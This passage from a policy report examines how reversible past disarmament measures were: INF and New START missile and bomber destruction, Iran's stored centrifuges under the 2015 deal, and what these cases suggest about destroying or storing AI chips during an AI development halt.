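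Russia formally left the agreement in October 2025. The Padova center dates the agreement's entry into force to 2011, but IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) concludes that it never took effect because Russia never officially published its ratification law.

Russia has probably not returned the 34 tonnes to weapons. Putin's 2016 decree barred any military use of them, and IPFM believes the ban still applies, but another decree could lift it. More reassuringly, both countries have far more weapons plutonium than they can use. For the same reason, completing the agreement would have done little to slow a new arms race. Bunn told Congress that disposal could contribute seriously to irreversibility only if it covered far more than 34 tonnes on each side.

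### Reversibility as a hedge

Some critics reject irreversibility as a goal. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* says irreversibility has acquired an "all but totemic importance" among supporters of disarmament. The essay contrasts Isaiah's prophecy about beating swords into plowshares with a verse from Joel that calls for beating plowshares into swords.

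Nuclear disarmament cannot be irreversible in the dictionary sense, because knowledge of the bomb will survive any treaty. A background paper from Wilton Park (2022), a British conference center, adds that civilian nuclear industry will survive too, and that a state's view of the threats it faces can change suddenly. Disarmament can still be made more or less difficult to reverse. A physicist who remembers how to design a warhead still needs fissile material, and some of the practical skill may disappear when the last generation of weapons workers dies.

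A second objection is that states may disarm more willingly if they know they could rearm. The American writer Jonathan Schell argued that this ability could deter cheating, because a state tempted to rebuild its arsenal would expect others to follow quickly, leaving it with no decisive advantage. The National Academy of Sciences argued that a state that can rebuild also has less reason to hide a few bombs as insurance. The Obama administration took a similar view in its 2010 nuclear policy review, which called for a skilled workforce and modern weapons infrastructure even in a world without nuclear weapons.

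The academy also warned that permitted weapons work would help a secret program and make it harder for inspectors to spot among the legal activity. In a crisis, it added, states that could rearm quickly might race to do so, each fearing that the other would finish first. Nuclear policy analysts James Acton and George Perkovich doubt that governments could keep good staff for decades in weapons plants that build nothing. They add that Schell's plan works only if no state can destroy another's weapons plants with conventional bombs, but that inspections would almost inevitably reveal where those plants are.

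## How missiles and bombers were destroyed under INF and New START

American and Soviet negotiators agreed on how to destroy particular weapons, down to where a crew should saw through a truck, although diplomats never agreed on what irreversible disarmament means in general. The negotiators wrote the first detailed rules for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The treaty came into force on June 1, 1988, and gave the two countries three years to destroy these missiles. START (1991) applied similar rules to long-range missiles, submarines and bombers. New START (2010) relaxed the rules, and the two countries were soon disputing whether the United States had really eliminated some of its weapons.

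### Counting the missiles first

Before destroying anything under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union declared how many missiles, launchers and pieces of support equipment they had at each site on November 1, 1987, in a memorandum attached to the treaty. After corrections the following July, the count was 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles, or 2,692 in all, according to Richter's history *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. The missiles and their equipment were at about 160 sites in nine countries.

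In July and August 1988, teams of ten inspectors visited the declared sites, apart from the missile factories, and compared what they found with the lists. Once a team named the site it wanted to see, the host country had one hour to stop missiles from leaving and nine hours to get the inspectors there. At the sites chosen for destroying missiles, inspectors also measured and weighed the missiles, and later teams used these figures to recognize each type.

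The lists had to stay accurate while thousands of items moved. A government gave 30 days' notice before it destroyed a missile, and it reported each destruction or transfer between sites within 48 hours of completing it. An inspector who arrived at a base at short notice therefore knew how many missiles should be there.

The count covered only missiles the two superpowers owned. Several of their allies owned missiles of the same types and destroyed them by their own decision, without INF inspections. Bulgaria kept its Soviet-made SS-23s until October 2002, more than eleven years after the Soviet Union destroyed its last INF missile.

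### Burning, exploding, cutting and launching

The INF Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* allowed the owner to remove and keep the nuclear warhead and guidance elements before destruction. The rest went to one of twelve elimination sites, eight Soviet and four American. An inspector from the other country recorded the type and number of items, and a team of up to 20 then watched the destruction.

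Crews burned or blew up the stages of most ballistic missiles, then crushed, flattened or burned whatever was left. They sliced cruise missiles in half lengthwise. They had to cut launchers at places that were "not assembly joints", because someone could bolt a launcher back together if it had been taken apart at the joints. For the Soviet SS-20, crews removed the mechanism that raised the missile and cut that mechanism in half. They also cut its mountings off the truck and sawed off at least 78 centimeters of the truck's frame behind the rear axle. Most of the truck was left intact, but it could no longer carry and launch an SS-20.

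For the first six months, each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them without warheads, and the Soviet Union got rid of 72 SS-20s this way. The negotiators tried to keep anyone from learning anything useful from these launches. The owner had to fire all the stages, could not record flight data beyond what safety required, and could not use the missile as a target for testing missile defenses. Stages burned on the ground could not carry measuring instruments either.

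When a crew finished, a representative of the country that owned the weapons and the leader of the inspectors confirmed the result in writing. The inspectors reported only facts and left their governments to judge whether the other side had complied. Crews demolished fixed shelters where they stood, dug up or blew up the foundations, and left the remains in view of satellites for six months or until inspectors visited. Each side could keep 15 missiles for display after making them unusable.

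The INF Treaty required shorter-range missiles and their launchers to be sent to separate elimination sites at least 1,000 kilometers apart, which slowed any reversal even before the destruction began. If the Soviet Union had decided halfway through to keep the weapons, it would have had to bring the missiles and launchers back together first, probably in view of American satellites.

By the end of May 1991, the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 missiles, along with 1,114 launchers and 7,771 other pieces of equipment. Richter counts more than 630 inspections in those three years. The US agency set up to carry them out and escort Soviet inspectors had an annual budget of $120 million.

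### Watching the factory gates

A missile factory could have replaced the destroyed missiles, much as running fabs would replace destroyed chips. The INF Treaty banned production of these missiles and allowed each side to keep as many as 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The Americans chose Votkinsk, in Russia, and the Soviets chose the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

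Votkinsk was difficult to monitor because it still made missiles. It had assembled the SS-20 and continued to assemble the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles' second stages looked much alike and differed in length by only a few centimeters. The plant therefore had to send every vehicle large enough to hold an SS-20 through a single gate, with one road and one rail line. Inspectors could measure and X-ray the cargo, and eight times a year they could look inside a missile's canister. They could also patrol the fence, but never had the right to enter the plant.

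The X-ray machine caused the most serious quarrel. In March 1989 the Soviets refused to let the Americans scan three railcars carrying missile stages, because the two sides had not agreed on how to operate the machine, store its recordings on magnetic tape and protect people from the radiation. The US secretary of state complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both sides worked out a compromise at the plant within days. An image good enough to expose a forbidden missile may also reveal details of a permitted one. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) expects the same conflict in monitoring AI.

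The SS-25 also complicated checks elsewhere, because the Soviet Union turned some former SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. Inspectors there could use radiation detectors to tell the single-warhead SS-25 from the three-warhead SS-20. In the first years of the INF Treaty, the United States could also ask the Soviet Union to open the shelter roofs at an SS-25 base within six hours, so that satellites could photograph the inside.

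### Submarines, silos and bombers

START limited long-range weapons without banning them, so inspectors had to tell whether a missile was one the owner could keep. Under a total ban, any missile found after the deadline would be a violation. START therefore required missiles for mobile launchers to carry unique identifiers, similar to serial numbers, which inspectors read before a crew destroyed the missile.

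The rules for destruction are in START's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*. The table compares some of them with those of the INF Treaty.

| Item | Treaty | What the owner had to do | How the other side checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-fuel ballistic missile | INF | Burn or blow up the stages, crush the front section | Inspectors watched |
| Cruise missile | INF | Cut the body in half lengthwise, cut off wings and tail | Inspectors watched |
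| Missile silo | START | Remove the door, then dig the silo out to 8 meters or blast it to 6 meters | Satellites, with the hole left open for 90 days |
| Submarine launch tubes | START | Remove the whole missile section, or cut out the tubes and the hull around them | Satellites |
| Heavy bomber | START | Cut off the tail, separate the wings, cut the rest of the fuselage in two | Satellites, with the remains in the open for up to 90 days, and inspection on request |

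A silo counted as holding a missile until a crew had excavated or blasted it, so a state could not lower its count by announcing a demolition and stopping halfway. The protocol allowed owners to reuse the truck from a destroyed launcher for permitted purposes, but they could not lengthen the frame again by welding anything onto it. They could return a submarine to sea after replacing its missile section with one that had no missile tubes.

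New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. It also set a combined limit of 800 on deployed and nondeployed missile launchers and bombers, which was meant to make a sudden breakout harder, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty did not limit missiles in storage.

New START's rules for eliminating weapons were far less demanding than START's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). This seems to be partly because Russia had complained about the cost of START's procedures, according to *New START controversies* (2018) by Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces. The US Air Force planned to remove 39 retired B-52G bombers from the treaty's count by cutting off only their tails, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

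Countries could also eliminate missiles by using them up. In 2024 the United States eliminated six Minuteman III missiles, three of them by test launch and two by firing their motors on the ground, according to the US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). Test launches give the owner useful data, which the INF rules had tried to prevent.

### Why inspectors could check the destruction

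Verification was much easier because the weapons were large and relatively few. Only a large vehicle or container can hold a missile stage, so inspectors at a factory gate could ignore anything smaller. The 2,692 missiles eliminated under INF over three years averaged about two and a half a day, few enough for people to watch their destruction. Neither advantage would apply to AI chips, which are small and number in the millions.

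The negotiators had settled the procedures beforehand, which also made verification easier. An inspector only had to check that the crew had cut a launcher where the protocol required, not judge whether it was beyond repair. Because the owner had already removed the warhead, watching the destruction revealed little about nuclear weapon design. The remains of silos and bombers lay in the open for weeks or months, so a government could check some of the work by satellite.

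These methods worked well for confirming that declared items had been destroyed. To find undeclared missiles, the two countries relied instead on short-notice visits, factory monitoring and their own intelligence.

### Launch tubes and bombers that could be converted back

New START also let a state keep a launcher or bomber and convert it so that it could no longer use nuclear missiles or bombs. The United States had met the treaty's limits by February 2018, partly by converting 41 B-52H bombers and 56 Trident launch tubes, four on each of its 14 missile submarines.

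As Podvig understands it, the crews removed the gas generator that ejects the missile from the tube and bolted the cover shut. Someone could presumably remove the bolts and install a new generator. He thinks the work on the bombers consisted largely of removing the socket that connects a nuclear weapon to the aircraft's equipment.

Russia's foreign ministry objected that the United States had met its limits partly through conversions that Russia could not confirm, according to the Russian news agency TASS. A year later, the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that in the worst case the converted tubes and bombers could carry 1,286 warheads (MPR News' *Russian official another nuclear pact with U.S. in trouble* (2019)). That would have nearly doubled the number the treaty let the United States deploy.

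The United States replied that New START did not require conversions to be irreversible, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* agrees. While the treaty was in force, Russian inspectors could check that the tubes were still unusable.

But the treaty did require that the other side be able to confirm the result, and that the owner give a demonstration if the procedure was ambiguous. The Americans gave one, according to *New START reductions completed* (2018), an earlier article on the same website as Podvig's. It didn't satisfy the Russians, and the treaty didn't specify what should happen next. In 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement recording their disagreement, but never issued it.

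Podvig first thought that Russia was probably right and suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. A reader then pointed out to him that the treaty's protocol lists removing the gas generator as one of the permitted methods. He concluded that Russia's case was weaker than he had thought but still had some merit. If he is right that Russia had wanted cheaper procedures, it was partly objecting to the result of its own request.

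The United States seems to have had the better argument on the wording, but Russia was right about the bombers. In 2024 the US Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear weapons to about 30 converted B-52s would cost $4.5 million, or roughly $150,000 each (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). An official called the work "relatively easy". Bills in Congress called for the work to begin within a month of the treaty's limits lifting in 2026, and the Air Force expected to finish by 2029. A bomber cut up under the START rules could not be restored for anything close to that price.

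The Americans were arguing about the years in which inspectors could visit, and the Russians about what the United States could do afterwards.

### What stayed, and what came back

The INF Treaty eliminated missiles and launchers but little else. Both countries kept their warheads, designs and engineers, and the Votkinsk plant went on building other missiles. The treaty exempted cruise missiles launched from ships and aircraft, although one of the American weapons it banned was a ground-launched version of the US Navy's Tomahawk.

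The INF Treaty lasted 31 years, but inspections ended on schedule in May 2001. When the United States and Russia began accusing each other of violations after 2014, they had no inspectors and no recent shared data to settle the dispute. The main American complaint concerned a Russian ground-launched cruise missile. The United States gave notice of withdrawal, and the treaty lapsed six months later, on August 2, 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

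On August 18, 2019, 16 days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States launched a Tomahawk from the ground and flew it more than 500 kilometers. In April 2024, the US Army sent Tomahawk-capable launchers to the Philippines. In November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

The destruction of the 2,692 missiles was thorough, but it added little to the time the United States needed to first test a replacement, because the exempt naval Tomahawk already existed. Deployment took longer, although some of the delay may have been due more to politics and budgets than to engineering. Both countries probably went without such missiles for many years because they preferred to, not because replacing them would have been hard.

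Russia suspended New START in February 2023, partly over what the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) calls the unsatisfactory implementation of certain aspects of the treaty. According to the US State Department, the United States stopped sharing its updated data that March and its notifications that June. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two countries with no legally binding limits on their nuclear forces.

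Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked. In July there were still no negotiations on a new treaty, according to Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*. She suggested that the nuclear powers could start by repeating their old statements about the dangers of nuclear competition. In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders did roughly that in Shenzhen, reaffirming that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

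Either country could now enlarge its deployed arsenal without replacing the launchers it destroyed, by loading stored warheads onto the bombers and missiles it still has. In 2019 the Federation of American Scientists estimated the American stockpile at 3,800 warheads and the Russian one at 4,350, of which each side counted fewer than 1,500 as deployed under New START. Each country could load its bombers first, then its submarines, and later its missiles in silos and on trucks.

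## How Iran's stored centrifuges returned to use

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran took about two thirds of its centrifuges out of service but destroyed almost none of them. It stored them at the Natanz enrichment plant, where the IAEA monitored them. About five years later, some of the stored machines were probably enriching uranium again. By then Iran was also building much better centrifuges, which eventually did far more to shorten the time it would need to make a bomb.

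### A deal built around one year

A centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium by separating the isotope U-235 from the much more common U-238. A single machine does little enrichment, so operators connect many in a group called a cascade and feed uranium hexafluoride gas into it.

The deal, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), traded limits on Iran's program for relief from sanctions. It took effect in January 2016. Iran's partners were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. US officials said they had designed it to keep Iran's breakout time at one year, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*

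Iran had to reduce its installed centrifuges from more than 19,000 to 6,104, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*. All the remaining machines were IR-1s, its oldest and weakest model. For ten years, only 5,060 of them could enrich uranium, all at Natanz. The other 1,044 stayed at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, where Iran could not enrich uranium for 15 years. The technical annex, *Annex I* from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), also limited Iran's uranium for 15 years. Iran could not enrich it beyond 3.67 percent U-235, a level suitable for power plants, or keep more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium.

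### Where the year came from

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The number of units depends on the amounts of feed (F), product (P) and waste (W), and on the share x of U-235 in each:

SWU = P × V(x of product) + W × V(x of waste) − F × V(x of feed)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

One bomb takes about 27 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. If the waste contains 0.35 percent U-235, producing that amount takes 6.7 tonnes of natural uranium and about 4,900 separative work units (SWU). The Washington Institute, an American think tank, rounds the SWU figure to 5,000.

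An IR-1 produces about 0.8 SWU a year, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges*, so 5,060 of them produce about 4,050 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium, they would need 15 months to make enough for a bomb.

Uranium that Iran had already enriched would shorten this time. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is U-235. At 3.67 percent enrichment, it is one in 27, so four fifths of the unwanted atoms are already gone. In *Coming Up Short*, the blogger strategicsimplicity puts the work needed to reach this level at 4.7 SWU per kilogram of uranium. The 203 kilograms Iran was permitted to hold therefore represent about 950 SWU of completed work. The remaining 4,050 SWU would take the permitted centrifuges one year.

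If Iran had about 850 kilograms of 3.67 percent uranium, enough for one bomb, it would need only about 1,000 more SWU. The table shows how much the machines and the uranium each contributed. Its figures are based on 4 SWU a year for each of the 1,000 IR-2ms, a newer model that Iran had installed before the deal, and exclude the time needed to rearrange the cascades.

| Centrifuges in use | Enough 3.67% uranium for a bomb | 300 kg of enriched gas | Natural uranium only |
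|---|---|---|---|
| About 19,000, all those installed before the deal | 0.7 months | 2.6 months | 3.3 months |
| About 9,000, those running before the deal | 1.7 months | 6.8 months | 8.3 months |
| 5,060, as the deal allowed | 3.0 months | 12 months | 15 months |

With its 9,000 running centrifuges and plenty of enriched uranium, Iran would have needed less than two months. Removing machines would have raised this only to three months, while removing uranium would have raised it to nearly seven. The uranium cap therefore added more time than the cut in running machines, but the two measures were about equally important if the 10,000 or so idle machines are included.

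The result is sensitive to each IR-1's output. If each produced a full SWU a year, which Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* describes as reasonable, the permitted machines and stock would give a breakout time of a little under ten months. Rearranging the cascades would add some time.

The one-year breakout time also depended on the surplus centrifuges staying in storage. The blogger calculated that if Iran reinstalled two cascades a month, the breakout time would fall to about nine months.

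### Storage for the centrifuges, concrete for the reactor

Iran removed about 10,000 IR-1s and the 1,000 IR-2ms from the main plant at Natanz, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. In the first weeks, crews took out about 147 IR-1s a day, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*. The crews moved the machines to Hall B of the same underground plant, together with pipes, valves and the electronics that control the rotors' speed.

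The IAEA was allowed to monitor the hall continuously for 15 years, using seals that could report their status electronically. Iran could take out an IR-1 only to replace one that had failed, and only after inspectors confirmed the failure. Inspectors also kept a numbered inventory of rotor tubes, the spinning part of a centrifuge, so that Iran could not secretly build new machines.

The negotiators knew how to disable a cascade more thoroughly. The EEAS text required Iran to remove the rotors from one IR-1 cascade at the Natanz pilot plant and inject epoxy resin into its pipes. It did not require this for any other cascade.

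They were also stricter with the unfinished reactor at Arak, whose original design would have produced about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for one weapon. Iran had to remove the calandria, the vessel that holds the fuel, and fill its openings with concrete. It would then rebuild the reactor to a design that makes much less plutonium. In January 2016 the IAEA (2016) verified that the old vessel was no longer usable.

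Even this was a compromise. The Iranian spokesman Behrouz Kamalvandi said on television that the other side had first wanted the vessel cut into pieces (transcript in MEMRI's *Iran's Atomic Energy Organization Spokesman Kamalvandi Explains What Is Being Done*, 2016). Iran refused because it wanted to keep the vessel whole as a symbol of its nuclear industry.

Three years later Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that Iran had secretly bought a second set of the tubes that go inside the vessel. He said that only the supreme leader had known (MEMRI, *Iran's Nuclear Chief Salehi*, 2019), and that if the negotiators had found out, they would have told Iran to fill those tubes with cement too.

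Salehi may have been exaggerating, since hardliners were accusing him of ruining the reactor. If he was telling the truth, inspectors had correctly verified the destruction of one set of parts while Iran had another. Even with the spare tubes, Iran would still have had to build a vessel. It never finished the reactor in either design. The concrete may have had little to do with that, because the reactor was not complete in 2016 either.

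### Why the negotiators accepted storage

One reason for storing the surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them was probably that IR-1s break down often. Under the annex, Iran had to use the stored machines as spares and could make new IR-1s only once the stock had fallen to 500. If Iran had destroyed the surplus, it would have needed a working production line to keep its 5,060 permitted machines running, and that line would have been harder to police than a sealed storage hall.

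The other likely reason is that Iran wanted to be able to put the centrifuges back into use. Salehi said Iran had expected the West to break its promises, so it had avoided destroying its bridges and had built new ones to return faster. Storage gave Iran this option, and the other governments relied on inspectors to warn them if Iran used it.

Critics doubted that the warning would be long enough. In 2015 the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Analysis* asked where Iran would keep the machines and whether it would take them apart. A few months before the deal, FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) saw little sign that Washington was demanding inspections intrusive enough to rule out a hidden stock of centrifuges. (FPRI is a think tank in Philadelphia.)

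In July 2016 Salehi said that Iran could restore its old enrichment capacity within 45 days. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, found this plausible because Iran had already installed more than 20,000 centrifuges and still had the pipes and electronics. Iran would have had to install about 240 machines a day at Natanz, much faster than it had removed them. If it had succeeded, its breakout time would have been roughly three months.

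Heinonen also warned, in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, that extra uranium alone could halve the breakout time within a few months. Iran was producing about 100 kilograms of enriched gas a month and had to sell or dilute whatever exceeded the cap. By the arithmetic above, halving the one-year breakout time would have taken about six months of production.

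Some of the limits were also due to expire. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), a Washington research group headed by the former weapons inspector David Albright, studied Iran's long-term centrifuge plan and estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by the deal's thirteenth year even if Iran obeyed every rule.

### The restart

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then broke them one after another.

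- July 2019: Iran's stock of enriched uranium passed the cap, and Iran began enriching beyond 3.67 percent.
- September 2019: Iran dropped the limits on research and told inspectors it was preparing the pilot plant for more advanced centrifuges, including 20 IR-2ms, as the IAEA (2019) reported.
- November 2019: Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow.
- January 2020: Iran announced that it no longer accepted any operational limits on its program, according to the IAEA.
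- November 2020: The first IR-2m cascade was in place in the underground plant at Natanz. The stock of low-enriched uranium had reached 2.4 tonnes, about twelve times the limit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Finishes Moving First Batch of Advanced Centrifuges Underground*.
- January 2021: Iran began enriching to 20 percent at Fordow.
- February 2021: A second IR-2m cascade was running, and Iran had begun installing the more powerful IR-6 at Fordow (Murphy (2021), in *Iran Deepens Breach of Nuclear Deal at Underground Enrichment Site*). Iran also ended the extra inspections, and the IAEA lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges.
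- April 2021: Iran had installed up to 1,044 IR-2ms and 348 IR-4s underground, as Murphy (2021), in *Iran Adds Machines at Enrichment Plant Struck by Blast*, reported. An explosion and power outage had just damaged an unknown number of machines there. The same month, Iran began enriching to 60 percent.
- June 2021: A temporary agreement to preserve recordings from the IAEA's cameras lapsed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report September 2021* (2021).
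- 2022: Iran ordered the removal of monitoring equipment. The IAEA put back only a fraction of it in 2023, according to VOA's *IAEA Reports*.
- August 2024: Iran had nearly 10,600 advanced centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of August 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024).

US officials gave breakout estimates at several points during these years. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, gives an unofficial estimate of 3.1 to 4.6 months for early 2020.

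| Date | Breakout estimate | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| While the deal was in force | About 12 months | US officials |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months | Institute for Science and International Security |
| January 2021 | 3 to 4 months | Antony Blinken, nominee for US secretary of state, citing public reporting |
| February 2023 | About 12 days | Colin Kahl, US under secretary of defense |
| July 2024 | 1 to 2 weeks | Blinken, as secretary of state |

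### How much the stored machines contributed

Most of the fall in breakout time had happened by February 2020, before Iran had put any stored IR-2ms into the underground plant. Iran was still relying mainly on the 6,104 IR-1s that the deal had left installed. But judging by later production figures, it had accumulated about a tonne of low-enriched uranium, more than enough for one bomb. That stockpile alone would cut the breakout time from a year to about three months, according to the first table.

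The stored machines had their largest effect over the following year. The six IR-2m cascades of April 2021 held almost exactly as many machines as Iran had put into storage, and most probably came from that stock. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* gives an output of 3 to 5 SWU a year per machine, so the six cascades together could produce 3,000 to 5,000 SWU a year. They roughly doubled the underground plant's capacity within about half a year.

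Iran left most of the stored IR-1s where they were. It was running about 7,000 IR-1s in November 2022, only about 900 more than the deal had allowed it to keep installed, and thousands were still in storage. By August 2024 the number installed had fallen to about 6,300. Iran may also have used some stored machines to replace ones that had broken or been damaged in the explosion.

Nearly all of the later growth came from new production. By February 2025 Iran had 39 IR-2m cascades, or nearly 6,800 machines, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025). Its total installed capacity was 58,800 SWU a year. The roughly 1,000 stored IR-2ms accounted for 5 to 9 percent of that capacity, and the 5,060 IR-1s that had never stopped running accounted for about 7 percent. The rest, more than four fifths, came from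 machines that Iran had built after the deal or hidden during it.

Inspectors can't fully tell these two sources apart. When Iran announced about 1,000 more IR-2ms in August 2022, the Institute for Science and International Security asked in *Iran's Latest Advanced Centrifuge Deployment* whether they were new or had been in secret storage. Heinonen had warned in 2016 that nobody outside Iran knew how many IR-2ms it had made.

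Research made the stored IR-1s less valuable. The deal had let Iran keep testing small numbers of advanced centrifuges, including the IR-6. The physicist Rob Goldston uses IAEA data to estimate that a cascade of 175 IR-6s produces 912 SWU a year, as much as 1,140 IR-1s. Iran had little reason to fill a hall with old machines once it could make enough of the new ones. Stored AI chips would probably lose value in the same way if research on better chips continued.

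Destroying the surplus in 2016 would have helped only moderately. Between April 2021 and August 2024, Iran added about 230 advanced centrifuges a month. At that pace, it could have replaced the 1,000 stored IR-2ms in four or five months. Replacing them would probably have taken longer in 2019, after the deal had restricted production for several years. Iran had also had trouble buying some of the materials before the deal.

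The argument for destruction was stronger by the end of 2021. JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges* reported that the Institute recommended destroying advanced centrifuges instead of mothballing them if governments revived the deal. By August 2024, Iran would have needed almost four years to replace all its advanced machines at the same pace, or less time if it had expanded its workshops.

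### Airstrikes and the return of UN sanctions

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States bombed three of them on June 22. The IAEA then withdrew its inspectors.

The attacks destroyed centrifuges, which the deal had not attempted. Albright's Institute for Science and International Security estimated that nearly 22,000 were destroyed, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). In a separate damage assessment, the institute concluded that the attacks had effectively destroyed the enrichment program, but noted that Iran still had enriched uranium and some centrifuges that it had made but not installed.

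In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but UN sanctions returned on September 28. Six older Security Council resolutions, which require Iran to stop all enrichment, have applied again since then, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Iran considers their return void. It ended the Cairo agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information.

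The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. In June Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, and the IAEA expected to resume inspections (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*).

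The bombed sites were still closed to inspectors in November. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The IAEA didn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

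The IAEA has been unable to count Iran's centrifuges since it lost access to the workshops in February 2021, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), so the fate of the remaining stored IR-1s is unknown. The agency has not visited the Arak reactor since May 2025, the month before attacks damaged it.

The largest uncertainty is the uranium. Just before the 2025 attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Most of it probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In early 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had kept some of it.

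Goldston calculates that 99 percent of the work needed to bring this stock to weapons grade is already done. The rest would take only 564 SWU. A single cascade of 175 IR-6s could finish the work for one bomb in about a month, and it would fit in a far smaller building than any of the plants that Israel and the United States bombed.

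## Destroying AI chips or keeping them in storage

A state that stores its AI chips under seal during a halt might unseal them in a crisis, as Iran probably did with some of its centrifuges, or it might leave them in storage because newer chips are better. Both the outcome and the case for destroying the chips depend mainly on whether chip factories keep running.

### From monitored use to the shredder

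The most reversible option is to leave chips where they are and have inspectors monitor their use. The MIRI draft does this for large data centers. For smaller clusters, its Article V requires owners to move their chips to declared sites. According to MIRI's notes on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by two of its researchers, owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors could check what the chips were running, or that they were switched off.

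MIRI expects intelligence agencies to find data centers of 100,000 H100-equivalents easily, and probably those of 10,000 too. It is unsure about those of 1,000 and thinks the search may become quite difficult below 100, although the draft's limit is 16. Finding the large sites might take days or weeks, and moving the chips would take longer because the declared sites might need new halls. The notes discuss a staged deadline of ten days for the largest sites and another thirty for those above 10,000, but this would give states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centers.

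Consolidation hardly lengthens the rebuild time, because a state that expelled the inspectors would already have its chips in large, working data centers. But consolidation lets other states count the chips, and it puts the chips where those states could destroy them if a member kept violating the treaty.

Cold storage means moving the chips from data centers to a warehouse, so anyone restarting would first have to reinstall them. Seals and cameras would show immediately if someone opened the warehouse, but inspectors would need to test the chips before sealing them, or they might spend years guarding worthless hardware.

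Disabling the chips, for example with an electronic lock, could slow a restart further. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip with thousands of "security blocks", each of which checks for a cryptographic license before the chip may work. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Existing chips have no such blocks, and MIRI thinks comparable mechanisms would need two to five years of development before they could withstand a competent state. Crews could also cut the power components off today's circuit boards, but a workshop could presumably undo this by moving the processor to a new board.

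The least reversible option is to shred the processor itself.

### Greenblatt's proposal to destroy a share of the chips

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches some level of capability. He argues that inspectors could easily confirm that a chip had been destroyed, but would find it hard to confirm that a working chip wasn't being used to advance AI. This is his reply to skeptics, who often say that nobody could enforce a deal to slow AI. He thinks destroying chips would probably be worse than a well-run comprehensive agreement, under which people could still use the chips for safety research or ordinary business.

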